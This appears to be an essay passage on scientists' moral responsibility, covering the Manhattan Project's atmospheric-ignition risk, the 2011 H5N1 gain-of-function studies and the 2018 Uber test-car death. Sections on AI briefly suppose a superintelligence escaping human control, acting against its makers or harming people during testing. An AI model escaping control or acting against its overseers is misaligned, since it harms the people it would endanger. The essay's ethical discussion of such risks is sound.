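According to Hackaday and Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), Teller and Konopinski reported their findings about six months before the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. But their report, LA-602, is dated 14 August 1946. The two men apparently wrote an earlier paper in 1943, which remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot be sure that the project relied on the argument in LA-602. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". LA-602 ends by acknowledging that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and recommends further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, ruled out the ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

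### Compton's three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and published a more dramatic account. As Hot Air retells it, Compton told Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this catastrophe. Yet Buck also wrote that Compton would have stopped the project only if the odds were worse than about three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly better. Later accounts differ on the figure. A *Guardian* report from May 2025, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

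Probably no one calculated such odds. LA-602 compares energy lost with energy gained, and this ratio is not a probability. The atmosphere could not ignite if the physics was right, but if the physicists had overlooked some reaction, they could not use the ratio to work out how likely ignition was. Bethe had dismissed the idea of ignition as soon as he heard it, and he published a rebuttal when another scientist revived it in the 1970s.

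Still, a careful builder should allow for mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about very small risks in general. The probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument for safety, if sound, rules out disaster, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The total risk is then ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, and all of it comes from the possibility of error. Bomb scientists did make such errors. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites newspaper reports that a hydrogen bomb tested on 1 March 1954 yielded about fourteen megatons, when its designers had expected four to six. They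 had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the yield.

The physicists deserve credit for taking the fear seriously and making assumptions unfavourable to their project. Their decision to settle the matter among themselves is harder to defend. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that they had told American civilian leaders about the danger, let alone the people it would have killed. Those people had not consented to the risk, which is an objection even if the risk was small.

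In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark put it at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wanted several companies to agree on a method and calculate the figure, which he thought would create political pressure for safety measures. The companies would have to publish their results for this to work.

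AI developers, however, have nothing like the nitrogen calculation. The physicists could name the reaction they feared and knew the main forces that governed it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and that people in the industry offer best guesses instead. A published Compton constant would therefore be largely opinion, and a company could choose assumptions that made the number small. Even so, publishing the number would prompt the public to ask why the company found it acceptable. Ord's guess of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI is about 33,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

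### Why they started

The project's scientists had a strong reason to begin. German chemists had discovered fission at the end of 1938. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that Germany might try to build extremely powerful bombs. A refusal by scientists in America to work on fission would not have stopped those in Germany, and few people would have wanted Hitler to have the only atomic bomb.

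Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked in Britain and then at Los Alamos, had a narrower reason for working on the bomb. He explained that the Allies needed one only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one, and that he "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans" (Miller, 2005, *Leaving Manhatten Project*).

Both versions of this reason depended on Germany being a serious competitor, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Germany had mostly given up by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they apparently made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. American intelligence officers found conclusive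 evidence only towards the end of 1944. A physicist at Los Alamos in 1943 was mistaken about the race but hardly to blame. Anyone who knew the truth and kept it from the physicists is more to blame, because the physicists went on doing dangerous work for a reason that no longer held.

Deterring Germany was never the only aim of the officials in charge. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which a military committee discussed where to drop the first bomb. The general view was that a concentration of Japanese ships would be the best target, partly because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn how to build a bomb from one that failed to explode. Two years later, as Germany neared defeat, Groves and a senior War Department official agreed that its defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to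 go ahead. Groves also said that abandoning the bomb would badly damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day in the fight against Germany. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for several more months. He asked to leave once it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He went into medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

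Joseph Rotblat wondered why others who had joined the bomb project out of fear of Germany did not leave too. Some were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to wait until after the test to debate its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists at Los Alamos had no moral scruples about leaving the decision to others.

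*Joseph Rotblat*, an account from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks he was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and the head of the British team, James Chadwick, had reasons to remove people who were not British after a quarrel with Groves over some French scientists. Rotblat himself warned that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. He published his account forty years after the event, so it is not the best evidence of what his colleagues were thinking.

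These complications matter because people cite Rotblat as proof that the others could have left. If Brown is right, leaving may have been easier for Rotblat than for an American with nowhere else to go. It was still hard for him. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union, and although they admitted it was worthless, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. His departure did not stop the bomb. Whether it was therefore pointless depends on whether it is a valid excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, as the companies now building advanced AI often argue.

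Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test. Fear of a German bomb could still explain the work the scientists had already done, but it could no longer justify finishing it. Anyone who stayed needed another reason, and ending the war with Japan was a serious one. But Rotblat's deterrent would have succeeded if nobody ever dropped it, while a bomb meant to force Japan's surrender would probably have to destroy a city, so a scientist could reasonably have accepted the first project and refused the second.

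Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, admitted many years later that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. This is a more ordinary failing than recklessness, and more forgivable in a junior scientist than in the people who ran the project. But he had the information he needed to reconsider his decision to join, and he failed to notice that he should.

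### The Franck Report and the advice of Oppenheimer's panel

Compton's laboratory in Chicago had finished its main work by 1945, and people there had more time to think. A committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, sent a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that scientists had formerly been able to disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries. The committee's members did not think they could do so now, because the dangers were infinitely greater and few other people knew of them.

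The Franck Report opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, whether or not governments could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that agreement required. If they could not, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so it was better to wait and build up a lead. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in the desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. It also answered the objection that scientists who had started the project should hardly object to its result. They had started it because they feared that Germany would build a bomb and use it without scruple, and Japan posed no such threat.

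Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton sent it on with a covering note that, in Byers's view, was meant to blunt its effect. Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence formed the scientific panel that advised the government's Interim Committee on atomic policy. On 16 June the panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", since no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

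The panel's share of the blame, if any, depends partly on whether its advice affected the outcome. The Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and historians believe that President Truman made his decision that day. The panel may have done little more than confirm his choice. But the point of asking an adviser is that he might say no, so giving careless advice is wrong even if careful advice would not have changed the decision.

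The advice was arguably careless. The panel was judging whether anything short of an attack would make Japan surrender, but Oppenheimer later testified that its members "didn't know beans" about the military situation there. They made a firm recommendation even though they told the government that they had no special competence in political and military problems. In their defence, the country was at war, the government expected an invasion of Japan to kill a great many people, and a demonstration might have failed. After the war, an official American survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before the planned invasion in November, even without the bombs. Historians still dispute that conclusion, and the panel did not have the survey's findings when it gave its advice.

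### Szilard's petition

Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project, but he now tried to prevent the bomb's use. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out any use of atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard then softened the petition to win more support. He and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It probably never reached Truman.

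Franck and his colleagues had argued mainly from the long-term interests of the United States. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), which he sent to colleagues at other laboratories, he pointed out that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. Germans who protested had risked their lives, while the scientists risked little more than their superiors' displeasure.

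Teller did not sign Szilard's petition. He told Szilard that the accident of having worked out this dreadful thing should not give scientists a say in how the country used it. This is a reasonable point about authority, since nobody had elected the physicists. But Szilard was asking only that the people with that authority consider what the scientists knew, and scientists can have a duty to warn even if they have no power to decide.

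### Bridgman and Douglas on the responsibility of scientists

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, gave Teller's view a more general form in 1947. He argued that scientists bear no special responsibility for the uses of their work, because they seldom apply their discoveries themselves and cannot foresee or control everything others will do with them. Society can prohibit uses it objects to. Bridgman compared requiring scientists to prevent harmful uses to requiring iron miners to make sure none of their metal reaches an enemy. He also feared that the burden would interfere with science, which benefits society.

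The philosopher Heather Douglas replied in 2003 that scientists need no special responsibility, because they share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. The value of the knowledge they produce does not exempt them. The duty covers only what a reasonable person in the scientist's position could foresee. Scientists could hand it over to someone else, but that person would have to oversee their research and sometimes stop it, so they would lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. Outsiders would also struggle to do the job, since often only the scientists understand new work well enough to see where it might lead.

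Bridgman and Douglas need not disagree about the early research. Nagamiya writes that no one in the 1930s could have foreseen that Fermi's experiments with neutrons would lead to a bomb, so neither Bridgman nor Douglas would blame Fermi for it. They disagree about Los Alamos, where Douglas has the better argument. Bridgman's miner digs up a metal with a thousand uses, but the scientists at Los Alamos were designing a weapon, and they knew who would have it and roughly what it would do. They may still have been right to build it, but they needed to justify doing so, and they could not do that by saying that others would decide how to use it.

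Bridgman did not think scientists could ignore every danger in their work. In March 1946, before the navy exploded an atomic bomb under water, he wrote to Bethe that he worried the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" exceedingly weak. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the safety argument was. The letter is consistent with what he wrote the following year. If the sea had caught fire, the experiment itself would have done the harm, rather than a politician or general misusing a discovery, and on any view of scientific responsibility the people who run an experiment have to answer for the harm it does.

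### Why an unaligned AI is unlike a bomb

In the *Szilárd Petition* (1945), reproduced by WW2DB, scientists told Truman that he had "the fateful decision" whether to sanction the use of the bomb. A bomb that works as designed destroys a city only if someone orders it dropped, so the scientists could say that much of the responsibility for Hiroshima lay with Truman, even if they kept some themselves. An unaligned superintelligence would act against its makers' wishes, so its makers could not say that a president had chosen the harm. The bomb is a closer comparison for AI that does what its owner wants, such as a system that a government orders to attack another country.

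AI developers may have less time to object than the atomic scientists had. Franck and Szilard waited until the bomb was almost ready and still had several weeks to argue against its use. A bomb in storage would not go off by itself during that time, but an unaligned system might start doing harm during testing, before anyone had decided to release it. Scientists who thought such a system too dangerous would have to say so before it was built.

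The bomb's makers are more open to blame than AI developers in one respect, because they were deliberately making a weapon that would kill people and had to justify the killing. AI developers are instead open to the charge of recklessness, as the physicists would have been if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere.

The original reason for building the bomb also applies poorly to superintelligence. An American bomb could deter a German one because the Americans would control it. A government that built an unaligned superintelligence to keep up with a rival would have no such weapon and would create a second danger to both countries.

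## Flu viruses altered in the laboratory: whether taking the risk is wrong even if nothing happens

In 2011 there was a public row over research in which scientists in two laboratories altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Critics accused them of endangering people all over the world. Leaded petrol and the atomic bomb caused deaths that somebody might be to blame for, but this research has no known victims. If the critics were right, a person can seriously wrong others without hurting them.

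### The two studies and the pauses that followed

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a strain that was contagious among ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. The US government paid for the work, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 might evolve by itself into a virus that could start a pandemic.

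Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The first argument was about publication. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that a board advising the US government on biosecurity asked the authors to leave out details that could help anyone "who would seek to do harm". The board later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

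Critics also worried that such a virus might escape by accident. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days so that others could debate it. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Giving up a year of their main work was a real concession, but the scientists themselves decided when the pause began and ended. The microbiologist David Relman later complained that it was unethical to put so many members of the public at risk and then consult only scientists. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, a study of the dispute's ethics for the US government, Selgelid (2016) found wide agreement that the public should have more say.

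Gain-of-function research is the usual name for work that gives a pathogen new abilities. In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked for a study of the risks and benefits. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes.

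The current American rules are much stricter. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that could seriously harm society and carries a substantial risk of, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. An independent body must review borderline projects before an agency funds them, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. Extending the ban to privately funded work would require a new law.

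In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the research, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Other specialists fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, said the policy might be both too lax and too strict, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

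### Thousands of deaths a year, or one escape in 33 billion years

During the 2014 pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* by multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the deaths it would cause. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year. In computer models, the chance that such an infection would escape control and spread widely ranged from 5% to 60%. Lipsitch and Inglesby based the number of people infected on past flu pandemics. For the share of those infected who would die, they used 60% as the worst case, close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1, and 1% for a much weakened virus.

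| Step in the calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year** | **0.01%** | **about 0.1%** |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths if there is a pandemic** | **about 17 million** | **about 1.6 billion** |
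| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | **about 1,700** | **about 1.6 million** |

Lipsitch and Inglesby published slightly different totals, 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. They also put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which looks like a mistake, because their own inputs give about 17 million.

The expected toll of 1,700 deaths a year is an average: in nearly every year nobody dies, and very rarely millions do. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories and years, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high, such as extra precautions in the laboratories concerned, and reasons why they might be too low, such as weaker standards in other countries. They wanted people with no stake in the outcome to do a fuller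 calculation.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory. He used the same American records but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus, so he put the starting rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by ten to allow for sealed cabinets, training and other precautions. He then reduced the result by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% of what remained for antiviral drugs. With ten people allowed into the laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

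Fouchier also thought an infected worker would be much less likely to pass the virus on. He divided the chance by 100 because vaccinated and treated people give off less virus, by another 100 because his hospital would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among humans. This lowered the maximum chance of onward spread from 60% to 0.003%. Multiplying that by one infection in a million years gives one escape in 33 billion years. At the upper end, the two estimates of yearly risk differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

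In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected that Fouchier had no data for two of his largest reductions, the factor of ten for precautions and the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many of the workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice.

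Their most important objection is that drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was safe. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as though they failed independently, but a single unnoticed mistake can defeat several at once.

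Fouchier's point about ferrets also weakens his own case. If results in ferrets are weak evidence about humans, the virus is less dangerous, but the experiment is also less useful for identifying dangerous natural viruses. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall had already argued that critics could hardly call the results useless for predicting human disease and also treat the virus as a proven threat to humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied with a hypothetical case in which only one altered strain in four is dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of what they had estimated, which is still very high, but health officials who used the results to pick out dangerous viruses in nature would be wrong three times out of four.

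Fouchier may well have run a safer laboratory than most. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious diseases institute, said the scientists had worked properly and under the safest conditions. But a figure like 33 billion years depends almost entirely on the assumptions being right, as the bomb physicists' safety argument did. Someone who is 99.9% sure of Fouchier's estimate and gives the remaining 0.1% to the lowest rival estimate should still expect nearly two deaths per laboratory-year.

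### Why a risk might wrong someone

Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing others to a chance of harm. The simplest account of when it is wrong is the expected-harm view. On this view, a risk is as bad as the harm multiplied by its probability, and taking it is permissible if the expected benefits are larger. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated the harm this way, and added that risky research should be compared with other uses of the same money and effort. Safer research, like risky research, might lead to discoveries that nobody can foresee.

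The expected-harm view adds up all benefits and harms, regardless of who receives them. As *Risk Ethics* points out, a big enough advantage for one person can then justify any disadvantage for another, and it makes no difference whether a man endangers himself or somebody else to get what he wants. Most people think it matters a great deal, and that a climber, for example, may risk his own life, but not a stranger's, to enjoy the view from a summit.

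On the rival view, each person has a claim not to be put at risk without consent or a fair share of the benefit. Medical research already roughly follows this principle. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appealed to the Nuremberg Code, which allows experiments that endanger life only if the benefits are large enough and nobody could get them more safely. The Code was written for people who take part in experiments. A bus driver in Jakarta takes no part in a flu experiment in Rotterdam and has had less chance to refuse the risk than any volunteer, but he could die if the virus escaped.

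But a strict rule of consent would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives to work exposes every pedestrian on the way to a small chance of death, and no driver could get permission from all of them. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, pointed out that even lighting a gas stove puts the neighbours at some risk of an explosion. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how improbable a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anybody's rights. Any answer seems arbitrary, but without one a right against risk would forbid ordinary activities like these.

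*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions to this problem. One is to set a threshold and ignore smaller risks. The American policy of 2026 has something like a threshold, since it exempts experiments that experts think could technically produce a more dangerous organism but are highly unlikely to. This exemption is sensible for ordinary pathogens, but it ignores how much harm the organism could do. A tiny chance of creating an organism that could kill a billion people may matter more than a large chance of creating one that makes a few hundred ill.

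The other solution is to let people impose risks if they compensate anyone they harm. Endörfer regards compensation as an important compromise between banning very beneficial activities and allowing them unconditionally. It works well enough for car crashes, where insurers can pay for injuries and the victims' families survive to receive the money, but no laboratory could pay for a pandemic that killed 17 million people.

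The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a better explanation of why driving is acceptable. He thinks that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that a fair system of risk-taking can override this right if it benefits the person exposed. The pedestrian also rides buses, eats food that came by lorry and may need an ambulance. He and other people put up with danger from each other's journeys. The laws on licences, speed and insurance stop drivers from imposing more than their share of the risk.

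Flu research doesn't fit this pattern well. A few laboratories create the risk, and nearly everyone in the world bears it. The benefits might also reach everyone, but they would probably reach some people sooner. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo argued that they would go mainly to people in richer countries, where more people can get vaccines and treatment. To be fair in Hansson's sense, the countries doing the research would therefore have to share its benefits, and probably give other countries some influence over which experiments go ahead. The American policy only encourages universities to include members of the local community on their review committees, which does nothing for people in other countries.

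The philosopher Johann Frick would ask whether the risk is justifiable to each person in advance, before anyone knows who will be unlucky. He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick thinks it is permissible to choose the second, although about a thousand children will almost certainly die, because it is a good gamble for each child. Others object that the children who die have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, and that this complaint should count even though nobody yet knows who they will be. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that this objection deserves to be taken seriously, but admits that it seems to forbid many things that most people think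 are fine.

Neither approach gives the flu researchers an easy justification. Judged in advance, the experiments are a good gamble for the bus driver only if they reduce his chance of dying in a natural pandemic by more than they increase his chance of dying in an artificial one. Fouchier argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because natural pandemics have come about every 30 years. That may be true, but the driver also needs to know how much of the natural danger the experiments would remove. If Fouchier's estimate is right, even a slight improvement in vaccines would leave the driver with little to complain about. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are closer to the truth, the improvement would have to save thousands of lives for every year that a laboratory did the experiments.

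The two sides could not settle this at the time, so blame depends largely on what it was reasonable to do while they disagreed. Pausing was reasonable. Resuming work based on one's own estimate was harder to defend, especially for a scientist whose funding and reputation depended on the research. But banning the work also does harm if it delays a vaccine. Most philosophers think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but that failing to prevent one still matters morally.

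### Two equally careless laboratories

Imagine two laboratories that work on dangerous flu viruses. To save time, both let staff carry samples to another building without testing whether the virus in them is dead. Both directors know this and neither stops it. In the first laboratory, the virus happens to be dead in every sample. In the second, one sample contains live virus, a technician falls ill and the flu kills 50,000 people.

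Most people would blame the second director far more. He might go to prison, while the first might get a warning letter if anyone found out. But both made the same decision for the same reason with the same information. The only difference was in one tube, which neither of them had looked at. This is the problem of moral luck, which Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous in the 1970s. We often blame people for results they didn't control, even though it seems obvious that people are to blame only for what they control.

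Some philosophers conclude that luck really makes the second director worse. Others think this is an illusion. A death draws attention to carelessness that would otherwise go unnoticed, and makes it seem more likely that someone was careless. These are good reasons to suspect the second director, but in this example we already know that both men were careless.

Michael Zimmerman, whose argument about ignorance would have excused many of the lead manufacturers, separates how much a person is to blame from how many things he is to blame for. On this view, the second director is to blame for 50,000 deaths and the first is not, but they are equally blameworthy. Clifford similarly held that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home. Results don't seem to change how badly someone behaved, but they can change what he must do afterwards. Williams described a lorry driver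 who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Likewise, the second director owes the families an apology and whatever help he can give, while the first has no such duty to anyone.

The law has to treat carelessness that causes harm differently from carelessness that doesn't, because carelessness can seldom be proved when it has no consequences. But the law still punishes dangerous driving when nobody is hurt, and hardly anyone thinks the driver has done wrong only if someone dies.

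### Blaming AI developers before anything goes wrong

If imposing an unjustified risk is wrong in itself, those who build advanced AI could be blameworthy now, even if no catastrophe ever comes. Under the original argument, makers are at fault for foreseeable and avoidable harm. The flu case suggests replacing *harm* with *risk of harm*. The revised argument applies readily to the AI industry, where several leaders have publicly put the chance of catastrophe far above the three in a million that Compton reportedly tolerated.

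A developer might say that he has not yet put anyone at risk, because nobody has built a superintelligence. This is a fair answer for a researcher whose work could just as well lead to something harmless. It is weaker for a company that has announced that it intends to build one, is raising money to do so, and has no agreed way of controlling it. Each step that makes a dangerous system more likely already increases the risk, although the company can still turn back before taking the largest one.

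A developer might also be right that the danger is imaginary, perhaps because any superintelligence would turn out friendly, just as the atmosphere could never have caught fire. It is then hard to see how he infringed anyone's right to safety. But he may still have been reckless, because he did not know there was no danger. A man who fires a gun at a crowd without checking whether it is loaded is reckless even if the chamber is empty. If he had good reasons to think it was empty, he is less reckless, or not reckless at all. So a developer's defence must rest on the evidence available when he took the risk, whatever the outcome.

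The best defence is that the benefits are worth the risk and that people would also die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, out of about 8 billion people now alive. To save that many people, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk by less, someone who counted only people now alive should prefer to go ahead. Someone who thinks a year's work could cut the risk from 10% to 9% should wait, because the expected saving is 80 million lives.

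This argument deserves to be taken seriously, since a pause that made nobody safer would be a terrible waste. But its figure for the benefit is a guess, and the argument leaves out everyone who might be born later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if humanity could one day settle much of the universe, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone could give future generations far less weight than that and still think that losing them all should count for something.

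Comparing racing ahead with doing nothing is also too simple, for the reason Lipsitch and Inglesby gave about flu. If narrower AI systems could find many of the same cures without being able to take over the world, only the additional benefit of a superintelligence can justify its additional risk. That risk would fall on billions of people, not only on the 30 million who might be saved. A man of 80 with cancer might reasonably accept a 10% chance of immediate death in return for a good chance of a cure. At present nobody is asking his healthy granddaughter whether she accepts the same risk, though she would gain much less from it.

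## The Uber test-car death of 2018: whether a learning machine leaves nobody to blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No autonomous test vehicle had killed anyone before. Unlike lead or a flu virus, a self-driving car has to work out what to do next, and its makers do not choose each turn of the wheel. Some philosophers conclude that such machines can leave a responsibility gap, with no human to blame. The Tempe crash is a good test of this idea because investigators could use the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail.

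### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object, for example as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", and used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg.

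| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
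| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian.

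The software planned to steer around her, but 1.2 seconds before impact there was no longer room. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. In such an emergency, Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second, in case the danger was not real or the human driver took over. The system did not warn the driver when that second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash it could not avoid. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

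The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with it turned on, varying Herzberg's path and speed and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber had technical reasons for these choices. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Needless hard braking is also dangerous. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although this often happens to ordinary cars too. But these reasons do not explain why Uber tested on public roads before it had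 solved the problem. After the fatal crash, its engineers changed the radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority.

### The driver and her employer

Uber relied on a human to prevent crashes that its software could not. Rafaela Vasquez, the driver, was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel. But while the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

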